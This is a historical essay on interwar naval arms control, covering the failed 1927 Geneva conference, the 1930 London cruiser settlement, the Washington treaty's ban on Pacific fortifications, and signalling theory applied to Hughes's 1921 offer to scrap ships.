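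The stated needs were less fixed than the delegates claimed. Jellicoe conceded that his navy could not stop every commerce raider, which undermined the case for seventy cruisers, or any other exact number. Beatty had told the Cabinet that this figure was based on the estimated strength of other navies, so it was not an absolute requirement. *Thorny Problem*, a press report of the time, quotes the chief American delegate, Hugh Gibson, as declining to state exact needs and relying on the Washington ratio instead. According to *Disarmament Conference*, another press report, his naval colleague Admiral Hilary Jones admitted that the existing smaller ships were not in that ratio and that Britain was much stronger in newer cruisers.

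### How the governments ran the conference

The two governments could have discovered the problem before they met. In September 1926 the British minister Lord Cecil told Gibson that Britain did not mind American equality but needed an absolute number of cruisers. Jones then went to London, where Beatty agreed "unequivocally" to equality in every class of ship. Jones and Coolidge thought this settled the matter, although the two governments had not agreed how many cruisers the equal fleets would have.

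The governments also did not exchange proposals before the opening session. Beatty remembered that Hughes had won over the public in 1921 by announcing his plan without warning, and he hoped to take some of the credit this time. "I would give nothing without a quid pro quo," he wrote. Cecil later complained that the secrecy had made the Americans arrive suspicious. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg took a two-week holiday soon after the invitations went out, and Chamberlain returned from his own holiday after the talks had begun, knowing little more than he could read in the newspapers.

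Naval officers had far more influence at Geneva than at Washington. Hughes had overruled his admirals in 1921, but Gibson was an ambassador of middling rank, and Jones was a full delegate beside him. The Evening Post's *American Proposals* (1927) reported as the conference opened that the plan satisfied both the navy and the diplomats, and that the American government did not expect to annoy its naval officers as it had in 1922. This made early opposition at home less likely, but it left little that Gibson could concede.

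Two episodes in Fanning's account show the effect. Gibson drafted a telegram suggesting that the United States accept fifteen heavy cruisers instead of twenty-five, but Jones and another admiral, Frank Schofield, persuaded him not to send it. Later, at Gibson's suggestion, the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that would have allowed Britain and the United States up to 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and twelve heavy cruisers each, and Japan 325,000 tons and eight heavy cruisers. Schofield rewrote the American telegram on the compromise and left out the arguments for concessions, so Kellogg received only the case against the plan. Schofield had already told a colleague that the United States had little to lose by breaking up the conference.

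Cecil, a British delegate, thought the conference was on the way to an agreement when the Cabinet called him and William Bridgeman, the navy minister, back to London. Churchill and Beatty were among those who feared that the two would concede too much. On 19 July, a month after the conference had opened, Gibson suggested in the telegram *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State* that the Americans use the interval to state their position plainly to the British government. The Cabinet insisted on 6-inch guns for the smaller cruisers, and the Americans would not give way either. The conference ended on 4 August.

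Many contemporaries blamed the conference's failure on a lobbyist, William Shearer. Three American shipbuilding companies had hired him when their industry feared that limits on cruisers would cost it up to $54 million in orders. He posed as a journalist in Geneva and supplied reporters with anti-British material. Fanning thinks he made little difference. Shearer learned few secrets, and French journalists first revealed the large British tonnage figure. He may even have helped naval limitation later. In 1929 he sued the shipbuilders for more money, and President Herbert Hoover encouraged an investigation that discredited opponents of a new agreement.

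### The Anglo-French compromise and the American cruiser act

After Geneva the British turned to France. In July 1928 the two governments agreed to propose limits on heavy cruisers and large submarines, but none on cruisers with 6-inch guns. The proposal would have left Britain free to build the ships it wanted most and restricted the ones the Americans wanted most. News of the agreement leaked in Paris before the British had told the other naval powers its terms. Jones complained that it would "close the spigot and leave the bunghole open", and Washington rejected the proposal in September.

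The compromise came out of consultation. Chamberlain had met Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, several times, and the two countries' naval staffs had worked out the details. The talks brought Britain and France closer, but they made the Americans suspect an attempt to get through the League what the United States had refused at Geneva. German officials feared that Britain and France had made secret agreements against Germany.

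Within days of hearing of the compromise, Kellogg decided that the best answer was to pass the cruiser bill then before Congress. The navy had first asked for 71 ships, including 25 heavy cruisers. Peace groups campaigned against the plan, and the House reduced it to fifteen heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier. One congressman said he would have opposed any new ships if the Geneva conference had not failed. The Senate approved the smaller programme in February 1929.

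Britain, meanwhile, was building less. Time reported in late 1927 that it would start only one of the three cruisers planned for the following year, and in January 1928 Bridgeman cancelled a heavy cruiser. This did not reassure Congress enough to stop the bill. But the bill is an imperfect measure of distrust, because many of the American navy's cruisers were old, and Time remarked that Coolidge was asking for ships the United States would have built even without the conference.

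### What Hoover and MacDonald changed

Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in Britain a few months later. Both wanted an agreement more than their predecessors, Coolidge and Stanley Baldwin, had. They also decided that this time the two governments would settle the main cruiser figures in private before inviting the other powers. MacDonald's ambassador and Stimson, now Secretary of State, agreed that civilians would do the negotiating.

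Gibson reopened the subject at the League commission in April by proposing a "yardstick", a formula for comparing unlike cruisers by displacement, guns and perhaps speed. He had secretly told the British about his speech beforehand, so their delegate was ready to welcome it. If, for example, a ton of heavy cruiser counted in full and a ton of light cruiser counted as three-quarters, a navy with 90,000 tons of heavy cruisers would equal one with 120,000 tons of light cruisers, and each could keep the type it preferred.

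The discount was hard to choose. MacDonald argued that one large cruiser was worth 2.5 to 4.5 small ones, which would have entitled Britain to many light cruisers. The US Navy's General Board said that no one could compare different classes of ship in this way and feared that the formula would leave the United States weaker. Hoover and Stimson then backed away from it, and by February 1930 the two governments had agreed that a yardstick was impossible. The yardstick was mainly useful for letting them restart negotiations without either giving up its 1927 position.

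The private talks made more progress. The British reduced their demand from seventy cruisers to fifty, and MacDonald postponed two ships that his predecessors had planned. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Geneva Naval Conference, 1927*, the two sides settled in 1929 on fifty cruisers and 339,000 tons but left the number of heavy cruisers open. The General Board wanted twenty-one for the United States and MacDonald had proposed eighteen, a difference of three ships. MacDonald visited Hoover in October without naval advisers, and Britain invited the other Washington powers to London while he was there.

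Civilian control also affected the choice of expert. Hoover chose as his chief naval adviser Admiral William Pratt, who favoured limitation and liked the 6-inch gun. Schofield estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of American naval officers disagreed with Pratt. The disagreement came partly from confusion about guns, because Pratt was thinking of a new, faster-firing 6-inch gun while the General Board was comparing the 8-inch gun with an older model. The American delegates heard both sides and accepted eighteen heavy cruisers in early February. Jones, another adviser Hoover had appointed, filed a dissenting report and went home.

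### The cruiser figures of 1930

The table gives the limits in the London treaty. The heavy-cruiser tonnages come from the Office of the Historian, and the light-cruiser figures from the treaty text.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy-cruiser tonnage | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light-cruiser tonnage | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
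| Total cruiser tonnage | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The London treaty allowed the United States 33,200 more tons of heavy cruisers than Britain, and Britain 48,700 more tons of light cruisers than the United States. If the two fleets were equal, as both governments claimed, a ton of light cruiser was worth about 0.68 of a ton of heavy cruiser. After failing to agree on a general formula, the negotiators had in effect reached a yardstick by bargaining over particular ships.

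Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but the United States promised not to begin its last three heavy cruisers until 1933, 1934 and 1935. Until 1936 Japan would therefore have about 70 per cent of the American heavy cruiser strength in service. It also received 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines.

Stimson and MacDonald had told the chief Japanese delegate the details of their agreement, hoping this would help persuade him. The Japanese government accepted the final terms, but the Japanese navy opposed them, and a leading Tokyo newspaper called them the "American proposal". The private agreement beforehand had reduced distrust between the United States and Britain but left Japan less room to bargain. Fanning suggests that the resentment in Japan may have outweighed the treaty's benefits.

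### A real conflict or a badly run conference

Poor management explains the failure at Geneva better than a conflict of interests. In 1930 Britain accepted 339,000 tons of cruisers, 61,000 less than the American maximum it had refused in 1927. The United States gave up seven of the twenty-five heavy cruisers it had wanted and agreed to limit heavy and light cruisers separately. The strategic needs of the two navies had hardly changed in three years. At Geneva, Gibson had considered accepting fifteen heavy cruisers, fewer than the eighteen the United States later received, so a deal was probably possible.

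The Depression cannot explain Britain's largest concession, because the British government agreed to fifty cruisers before the Wall Street crash in late October 1929. A realist could give more weight to the American cruiser act. At Geneva, Kellogg thought the United States had nothing to offer in exchange for British cuts, but by 1930 it could agree not to build ships that Congress had approved. The act probably strengthened Hoover's position. But the British already knew in 1927 that the Americans could outbuild them, as Cecil reported from Geneva, so that threat alone does not explain the change.

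Better organisation would not have been enough without leaders who wanted to use it. Fanning attributes the difference between Washington and Geneva mainly to the leaders' determination, and Coolidge and Baldwin could have controlled their admirals if they had cared more about the result. Agreement returned only after both had left office, as the realist account predicts for the aftermath of a failed conference. The institutionalist account also has some support, because the London negotiators could build on the tentative agreements about destroyers and submarines reached at Geneva.

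The conflict over cruisers was nevertheless real. In 1934, when British officials were preparing for the next London conference, the Admiralty again asked for seventy cruisers. The 1930 bargain had set aside that number for a few years but had not changed the navy's view of what Britain needed.

Even good management could not bring France and Italy into the new cruiser limits in 1930. Italy still demanded a fleet equal to France's, and France refused. The French would reduce their demands only in return for a British promise of help, which MacDonald knew Parliament would not support. Stimson confused matters in March by telling MacDonald that the United States might join a limited agreement to consult, an idea Hoover then rejected. But clearer messages from the Americans would not have satisfied France, because it wanted more than consultation.

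The two conferences give little support to the idea that meeting reduces distrust by itself. At Geneva the delegates defended public positions that their governments had never compared in private, and each side came to doubt the other's good faith. Relations improved in 1929 because two leaders who already wanted an agreement made concessions before their delegations met. In this case some of the confidence had to come before the treaty, though Stimson's account of naval agreements may describe what can follow one. He told the Senate in 1930 that they formed a "beneficent circle", in which limits produced confidence and confidence made further limits possible.

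## The ban on new Pacific fortifications

A fleet needs harbours where it can refuel and repair. Article XIX of the 1922 naval treaty, the non-fortification clause, barred the United States, the British Empire and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Katō had asked for this ban in return for accepting the 60 per cent ratio.

### What the clause froze

The clause kept fortifications and naval bases as they stood when the powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It applied to these places:

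| Power | Frozen | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All its Pacific islands, present or future, including Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, unless exempt | Hawaii; other islands close to the coasts of the United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong; all its Pacific islands east of 110° east, present or future, unless exempt | Islands close to Canada; Australia and its territories; New Zealand; places west of 110° east, including Singapore |
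| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoo (Ryukyu) Islands, Formosa, the Pescadores and any islands it acquired later | The main home islands |

The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States barred the three governments from establishing new fortifications or naval bases in the places it covered, expanding ship repair and maintenance facilities there, or increasing coast defences. They could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment, as armed forces normally do in peacetime. A garrison with four old coastal guns could therefore install four new ones but not a fifth. The text did not specify how much better the new guns could be.

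The clause did not mention troops, aircraft or submarines. Schofield (1923), then a captain, said in a confidential lecture at the Army War College, *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy*, that nothing in the treaty prevented the United States from keeping unlimited submarines and aircraft in the Philippines. Four years later, he helped to block a compromise at Geneva.

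The line at 110° east left out Singapore, which lies at about 104°. In June 1921, five months before the conference, the British Admiralty had decided to develop a base there. Schofield remarked that nobody at Washington had proposed to include Singapore, although it fell well within the principle of the clause. A strong British fleet based there could stop any Asian navy heading for Australia or the Indian Ocean. But Singapore was about twice as far from Japan's main naval bases as Guam, so a base there worried Japan less than one on Guam would have.

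Japan began to comply before the treaty took effect. Within a month of signing, its consul-general in Sydney published a cable announcing that Japan was stopping work on fortifications in the Bonins and Oshima and maintaining those on Formosa and the Pescadores (the Press, *Pacific Fortifications*, 1922).

### The bargain of December 1921

Katō explained his request to Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, on 2 December 1921. American officials reviewed the minutes in 1936, and Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* quotes them at length. Katō said he did not know how to justify 60 per cent to the Japanese public, and that news of fortifications on American islands always caused alarm in Japan. He said Japan would not fortify Formosa, the Pescadores or Oshima if the United States added nothing to its bases and fortifications in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii.

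The day before, Hughes had suggested a lighter rule, because he doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own possessions. Either country could have built fortifications in the Pacific, but it would have had to notify the other, which could then have ended the whole naval agreement. The ban that Katō obtained protected Japan better, because Japan would have needed years to replace the unfinished battleships it had scrapped after learning that the Americans were fortifying Guam.

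Both sides compromised on the list of islands. The United States kept Hawaii out of the ban. According to a report in Papers Past, the Japanese cabinet decided in January to insist that the Bonin and Ryukyu groups belonged to the Japanese mainland, which would have exempted them. A State Department record shows that Hughes wanted it to be clear which islands made up Japan proper. The final text listed both groups among the islands covered by the ban.

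In 1932 Stimson claimed that the Washington agreements depended on one another. Braisted finds little contemporary evidence for this and sees only slender links between the naval and Far Eastern sides of the conference. Yet in the minutes that Pell quotes, Hughes told Katō that he could consider a freeze on fortifications only as part of a settlement that included the naval limits and the Four-Power Treaty. Stimson was therefore right that these three were linked, but nothing in those minutes links them to the treaty on China, which he was trying to defend.

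### Why distance made the ratio tolerable

A naval critic writing in April 1922 set out the geography in an article reproduced as Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922). He gave these distances:

| Route | Miles |
|---|---|
| San Francisco to Hawaii | 2,100 |
| Hawaii to Guam | 3,300 |
| Guam to Manila | 1,523 |
| Japan's main naval bases to Guam or the Philippines | Under 1,400 |

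By the critic's figures, a battle fleet could steam about 4,000 miles without refuelling, enough to reach Guam from Hawaii but not the Philippines, nearly 5,000 miles away. Without a secure fuel supply at Guam, the fleet had to save enough fuel to get back, which cut its useful range to about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, 1,300 miles short of Guam. He expected Japan to take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks of the start of a war, and thought the United States would then need about three years to regain a base in the region.

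The fleet needed a protected harbour as well as fuel. Schofield did not count even Pearl Harbor as a real naval base, because it had docks and workshops but no protected anchorage large enough for the fleet. He estimated that the fleet and its supply ships would number at least 600 vessels and cover 1,200 square miles at sea. Without a harbour ready for these ships in the Far East, the Americans would have to seize one, pitting their few battleships against Japan's large army.

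The United States could lose its advantage in numbers that way. Its margin of 210,000 tons in capital ships equalled six ships of the largest size allowed. If it lost six such ships on the way to Japanese waters, or had to leave them in dock or in the Atlantic, the two fleets would have equal capital-ship tonnage when they met. In his article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Dingman therefore presents the clause as Katō's remedy for the 60 per cent ratio.

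The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, thinks the treaty left neither navy able to conduct offensive operations. The critic of 1922 thought the United States had practically disarmed in the Far East while Japan remained "overwhelmingly armed" there, and that the argument over 60 or 70 per cent had only distracted attention from this. The two views are compatible. Neither fleet could easily attack the other's home waters, but Guam and the Philippines lay close to Japan, and nothing of similar value to Japan lay close to Hawaii.

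### War Plan Orange

War Plan Orange was the American army and navy's plan for a war with Japan. The navy had assumed it would first have to defend Guam and the Philippines. After the Washington conference, its planners also prepared for a war in which Japan captured the Philippines and the navy had to recover them, a much harder task. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (1966), a dissertation based partly on the General Board's papers, attributes this change to the 5:3 ratio and the scrapping of new battleships, so the ban on bases was one of several reasons for it.

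Officers disagreed about how to cross the Pacific. Schofield wanted to relieve Manila Bay as fast as possible. He proposed an army force that could embark at 48 hours' notice, with its artillery and stores already on Corregidor, the fortified island at the mouth of the bay. The garrison would have to hold out for two months. He rejected capturing the islands along the route one by one, but conceded that the services might have to do this if they neglected to prepare in peacetime.

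The slower method prevailed. In the U.S. Naval Institute interview *Agents of Innovation* (2009), the historian John Kuehn describes the pre-war plan as a step-by-step advance through the islands to retake the Philippines and then strangle Japan's economy. Andrade records that the General Board called for another revision in October 1930, because Congress had not decided on a building programme and the army had only 11,000 men in the Philippines. The navy put off the revision, hoping Congress would soon vote for more ships.

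### Ships that could do without bases

Kuehn argues that the clause encouraged the navy to design a fleet that hardly needed bases on land. In 1922 the General Board wrote a general naval policy based on the treaty, and the navy distributed it throughout the fleet as a handbill. Kuehn's examples of what followed include the modernisation of battleships and a plan for mobile bases with floating dry docks, which would let the fleet take its repair facilities with it.

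Oil was an important part of the modernisation. Six of the eighteen capital ships the United States kept still burned coal in 1923, and Schofield wanted to convert them because oil gave a ship a longer range and allowed it to refuel at sea. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the Chief of Naval Operations, recommended longer-range submarines and more aircraft carriers to make up for the lost bases, as well as modernised battleships and large cruisers. By the mid-1930s, according to Dingman, the navy was planning new submarines and carriers with twice the cruising range of their predecessors.

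It is hard to tell how much of this the clause caused. In *Agents of Innovation*, a review of Kuehn's book, Pearlman (2010) thinks Kuehn has proved that the treaty made the navy stronger by 1941. But the width of the Pacific would have led designers in the same direction anyway. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Plan for a "Self-Propelled Floating Dry Dock"* shows a design from September 1920, which followed a Naval War College student's proposal that March. Kuehn claims only that the navy produced the blueprint for such a fleet under the treaty, not most of the ships. One of his examples, a cruiser with a flight deck, was in a bill that Congress failed to act on in 1931.

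Schofield said that Japan had also enlarged its planned cruisers and submarines immediately after the conference to extend their range. According to reports he had seen, its newest submarine could operate off the American Pacific coast and return home without refuelling. The clause kept the two fleets apart at first, but both navies responded by designing ships that could cross the distance between them.

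### The objection that the clause exposed the Philippines

The General Board had opposed any limit on the bases the fleet would need on its way to the western Pacific. Schofield complained that the United States had given up its new battleships and its right to build bases for "a better international feeling" and received nothing in return. On this view, the Americans had reassured Japan by leaving their own colony undefended.

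Some senators thought Japan had later broken its side of the bargain. When the London treaty of 1930 gave Japan about 70 per cent of American strength in several types of smaller warship, Senator George Moses proposed a reservation declaring that this ratio cancelled the ban on fortifications.

Andrade answers the critics that the navy lost little, because Congress would certainly have refused to pay for the bases even without a treaty. The United States had held Guam and the Philippines since 1898 and built no major fleet base in either during the 24 years before the treaty, which supports his argument. But "certainly" is too strong, because Congress had approved a huge shipbuilding programme in 1916, and without the clause it could have reconsidered the bases after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931.

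The United States was unlikely to build the bases, so it gave up little by promising not to, which also limits what the promise could have revealed about American intentions. The promise still had some value to Japan, whose naval planners could not rely on Congress to remain unwilling for fifteen years.

The concession also left American officers worried that Japan might seek more. Braisted reports that before the Geneva conference of 1927, the General Board heard that Japan might try to extend the ban to Hawaii and perhaps even Panama. The Board thought Britain might help resist this, since Britain would want to keep strengthening Singapore.

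### Japan's mandated islands

Article XIX did not cover the Marshall, Caroline, Palau and northern Mariana islands, which Japan had captured from Germany in 1914 and governed under a League of Nations mandate. The mandate prohibited military bases and fortifications there. The United States was not a member of the League, but Japan made it the same promise in a treaty of February 1922. Japan had to send the League a yearly report on the islands, and the League had no right to inspect them.

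These islands lay along the American route from Hawaii to the Philippines. Jaluit, an atoll in the Marshalls, was less than 2,000 miles from Hawaii and about as far from Guam. Japanese ships based there could have attacked the American fleet's supply line. During the First World War, merchant crews who had sailed nearby reported that Japan was turning Jaluit into a military base, which alarmed the Wilson administration.

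The Nelson Evening Mail's *Japan and Pacific Islands* (1921) reported that Ambassador Shidehara Kijūrō had denied "categorically" that Japan was fortifying, or intended to fortify, any Pacific island north of the equator. A year later Japan announced that it was stopping fortification work in the Bonins and Oshima, which are both north of the equator. Shidehara may have been thinking only of the former German islands, or the work may have begun after he spoke. Even so, foreign navies had a reason to distrust the next denial, and no inspector could check it. Japan kept the former German islands after it left the League in 1935.

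### The end of the clause and the argument over Guam

Article XIX expired with the rest of the treaty on 31 December 1936. Britain had proposed to renew it as a separate agreement, but Pell's memorandum shows that American officials found the British reasons inconsistent. In February 1936 a British diplomat had said that renewal would help his government resist pressure to fortify Hong Kong. Later the British wanted to amend the clause so that they could fortify Hong Kong.

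The Americans at Pell's meeting had no plans to build bases. Admiral William Standley, the Chief of Naval Operations, said the United States was certainly not going to fortify Manila and Corregidor. General Stanley Embick said the army considered the Philippines indefensible. The Americans nevertheless opposed renewing the clause. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, called it one link in a chain that Japan had already broken in three or four places. He recognised that Japan might take a refusal as a sign of hostility, but he expected talks on the clause to lead to a non-aggression pact that would constrain Britain and the United States and leave Japan free to deal with the Soviet Union.

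The United States therefore refused to renew its promise not to build new Pacific fortifications, although it did not intend to build any. It had made that promise in return for Japan's acceptance of the naval ratio, which Japan had since rejected.

Two years later a board under Admiral Arthur Hepburn reported that Guam was practically defenceless against a major power. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944) reprints the board's view that a strong fleet base there would make the Philippines practically immune to a major attack. The army and navy had recommended such a base in 1919, before the treaty ruled it out. Admiral William Leahy, Standley's successor, estimated that making Guam difficult to capture would cost about $80 million, and that building a base that could hold out indefinitely would cost about $200 million.

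The navy asked for neither. In early 1939 it requested only $5 million for a breakwater, dredging and seaplane facilities. On 23 February the House of Representatives voted 205 to 168 to remove this money from the bill.

Senator David Walsh, who had introduced the matching bill in the Senate, insisted in his history that Congress had never voted on fortifying Guam. He was correct, because the vote concerned only the harbour works. But the chairman of the House naval committee had told members that opponents objected because they believed the navy meant to turn Guam into a fortified base. A House that rejected $5 million for that reason was unlikely to approve $200 million, so the vote supports Andrade's argument, at least for 1939.

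Japan captured Guam in December 1941. American forces retook it in the summer of 1944, slightly sooner than the three years the naval critic had predicted in 1922.

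## When restraint shows peaceful intentions

The central claim of reassurance theory, in the study of international relations, is that a rival can learn about a state's aims from an act of restraint only if a state with hostile aims would have been less willing to do it. A state that gives up something it never meant to use therefore reveals little about what it wants.

### Two types of state

The political scientist Charles Glaser divides states into security-seeking states, which want only to protect what they have, and greedy or expansionist states, which want to change the status quo in their favour. A George Washington University article on his work (2012) presents this division as a deliberate simplification.

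A government needs to know whether it faces a greedy state or an insecure one, because the two call for different policies. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear factor* that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but that the security dilemma makes the choice harder with an insecure one.

A peaceful state may build warships out of fear and an aggressive one out of ambition, so shipbuilding alone does not show which type a state is. Either type may also stop building, for instance because it has run out of money. An observer therefore has to ask how likely each type would have been to act as the state did.

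### How much an offer can reveal

Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its rival is a security-seeker or an expansionist. The rival then offers to scrap ships. If 80 per cent of security-seekers would make such an offer but only 20 per cent of expansionists would, then 100 states of each type would make 100 offers in total, 80 of them from security-seekers. The government should therefore now put the chance that its rival is a security-seeker at 80 per cent.

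Suppose money troubles lead 70 per cent of expansionists to make the offer too. There are then 150 offers, of which 80 come from security-seekers, and the government's belief that the rival has peaceful aims rises only to about 53 per cent. The rival scraps as many ships as before, but the government learns much less about its aims.

The table adds three variations. All the numbers are invented.

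| Belief in peaceful aims before | Security-seekers who would offer | Expansionists who would offer | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 70% | 22% |

The third row allows for money troubles also pushing security-seekers to make offers, which helps only a little. The last two rows show a more suspicious government, such as one that listens mainly to its admirals. Even a strong signal raises its estimate that the other side is a security-seeker to only 50%, and a weak one hardly changes it.

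### Finding a signal of the right size

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than others to take risks to cooperate. His model has two rounds, and the first is a test before a more important decision.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) use simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A security-seeker values mutual restraint at 2, arming while the other side holds back at 1, an arms race at 0, and holding back alone at −1. An expansionist values mutual restraint at 1 and arming alone at 2. Both types lose equally when exploited, but only the expansionist would rather exploit a rival than cooperate with it.

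Suppose each side thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other is a security-seeker. The table gives the average payoff across the two rounds from holding back or arming in the first round. It assumes that a security-seeking rival holds back at first, that an expansionist rival arms, and that a security-seeker trusts anyone who held back.

| First-round stakes, as a share of second-round stakes | Security-seeker: hold back / arm | Expansionist: hold back / arm | Who holds back |
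|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.04 | Both types |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only the security-seeker |
| 100% | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 | Neither |

When the first round matters little, the expansionist also holds back so that it can exploit the other side's trust later. When the first round matters as much as the second, even a security-seeker is too afraid to hold back. With these payoffs, restraint distinguishes the two types when the first round's stakes are between 40 and about 67 per cent of the second's. If the chance of facing a security-seeker is only 10 per cent, that range falls to 20 to 25 per cent. Kydd concludes that security-seekers can always find a suitable signal, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", but deeper distrust requires a smaller first step.

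Sceptics doubt that governments can find this range in practice. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to show its motives. He thinks this is no easier where defence has the advantage, because although restraint is then less dangerous, all states tend to choose defensive forces, whatever their aims, and only a very large concession stands out. In his view, a state can reveal its motives safely only when offensive and defensive forces are easy to tell apart and neither has the advantage. Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic and finds that the dilemma almost always leads great powers to compete.

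The Pacific of 1921 met neither of Montgomery's conditions. Distance favoured the defender, and a battleship could protect a coast or attack one. *Pacific Confrontations* (Clark, 2016), an undergraduate thesis on Japanese-American relations, likewise argues that the fleets of the period, which combined great mobility with heavy guns, could defend or attack.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment. As the model predicts, security-seeking players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation harder, although Kydd had said it need not. The players were not statesmen, and the experiment reproduced only the model's incentives. Still, the results suggest that even a sound signal of peaceful intentions may leave the other side unsure of them.

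### Hughes's offer as a signal

President Harding opened the Washington conference with assurances of good will. "Content with what we have, we seek nothing which is another's," he said, according to the US Senate's 1921 printing of the opening addresses. An expansionist president could have said the same without giving anything up. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that states can sometimes reassure each other just by keeping up a cooperative account of their policy, because a hostile state has to give something up to hide its real one. That argument applies less to a single speech, which even a hostile state could easily keep up.

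Hughes then offered ships. The Spectator (1921), a British weekly, reported the American share as 15 new capital ships, which would have totalled 618,000 tons when finished, and 15 older ones of 227,740 tons. Together they came to about 846,000 tons. Arms Control Wonk compares what Hughes proposed with what each power finally gave up:

| Power | Proposed by Hughes (tons) | Given up under the treaty (tons) |
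|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 |

The Japanese figures leave out eight planned ships that Japan had not started. The United States accounted for about 45 per cent of the proposed tonnage and 43 per cent of the final tonnage, so its offer changed little during the bargaining.

The unfinished ships were the most informative part of Hughes's offer. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on them, and some were between 60 and 80 per cent complete. Scrapping them would not recover that money, so the sacrifice was the ships themselves. Finishing a battleship that is 80 per cent complete takes only about a fifth of its total cost, and a government that wanted a dominant fleet would have been very reluctant to give one up, even if money was short. Cancelling a ship that has not been started shows less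 about a government's aims because it saves the whole cost.

There are still three reasons why an expansionist government might have made the same offer.

- **Hughes asked for something in return.** The United States would scrap its ships only if the others accepted the plan, and he said that no power should make such sacrifices alone. A government that expected a refusal could have made the offer as a bluff and blamed the others for the failure.
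- **The plan suited the United States.** *The Purposes of Arms Control* counts the ratio imposed on Japan among the cases in which states used arms control to gain an advantage. A government with designs on East Asia might have welcomed a treaty that kept Japan's fleet at 60 per cent of its own.
- **The country wanted to save money.** Harding himself said that, even without finer sentiments, "the cold, hard facts of excessive cost" called for smaller forces. Costlow argues more generally that the treaty followed political decisions that the American, British and Japanese governments had already taken.

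If Hughes was bluffing, the bluff was dangerous, because he named the ships in public and the other powers could have accepted at once. The argument that the United States made the offer for its own advantage is stronger, but anyone who makes it has to explain why an ambitious country that could outbuild everyone would settle for equality with Britain. The offer was therefore good evidence that the Harding administration did not want the naval supremacy that Wilson had once sought. It was weaker evidence about what the United States would do in China, where Japan had most to fear from American policy.

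Whether saving money on ships shows peaceful intentions depends on why a country does it. A government that cannot pay for ships may still want to use them, so its restraint reveals little about its aims. A legislature that could pay but prefers not to gives some evidence of what the country wants. The United States in 1921 was closer to the second case, though whether it would have cancelled the ships without a treaty is disputed. Japan was closer to the first, since Katō had concluded that it could not afford to keep up. The Americans could therefore learn less about Japan's aims from its acceptance of limits than Japan could learn about theirs from the American offer.

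Hughes's first step was also much larger than Kydd's theory recommends for distrustful rivals. He could risk it because all three powers would give up ships together, under a treaty, and the scrapping was easy to watch. These safeguards made the United States less vulnerable, but they also made the offer easier for an expansionist state to accept.

### The scrapping and the years below the limits

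A government that had bluffed could still have kept its ships for almost two years after the speech of November 1921. Neither the offer in that speech nor the signing of the treaty in February 1922 was binding. The Senate approved the treaty that March, but the duty to scrap ships became binding only when the powers deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, according to the notes to the treaty's text in Foreign Relations of the United States.

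Scrapping the ships was a stronger signal than the speech because it was hard to reverse. But every party was by then carrying out a legal duty, and an expansionist state that thought the treaty worth keeping would also have scrapped its ships on schedule. The scrapping removed any doubt that the Americans had meant their offer, but it gave less evidence of why they had made it.

The United States also built less than it was allowed to. Its two large carriers of 1927 used only 66,000 declared tons of its 135,000-ton carrier allowance, and it fell behind Japan in modern cruisers. Since no rule required this restraint and no other power had made concessions in return, it could have been a better signal of peaceful intentions than the treaty.

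Foreign governments could see that American restraint came from Congress, which had held back the money while the navy kept asking for ships. This weakened it as a sign of peaceful intentions. *Arms Control Wonk* quotes Stimson's later view that construction in the years after the 1930 treaty was prevented by Congress and the President, with public support, rather than by the treaty. In 1936, American plans still did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Foreign observers could reasonably conclude that the United States was unlikely to start a distant war soon, but not that this would last. Congress's approval of fifteen heavy cruisers in February 1929 had shown how quickly the mood could change.

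### Who had to be convinced

Hughes was speaking to several audiences. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) describes a hall packed with prime ministers, admirals, all of Congress and about 400 journalists. Hughes offered Congress a plan that would save money and told the foreign delegates which of their own ships they would lose. Because journalists were there, any government that refused would have to explain itself at home.

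A signal has to surprise people to change their minds, and Hughes's offer did. The Spectator wrote that it "positively startled everybody who heard it", and praised Hughes for starting with the ships instead of waiting for a political settlement. But a British weekly was easy to persuade, since many people in Britain already wanted an agreement with the United States.

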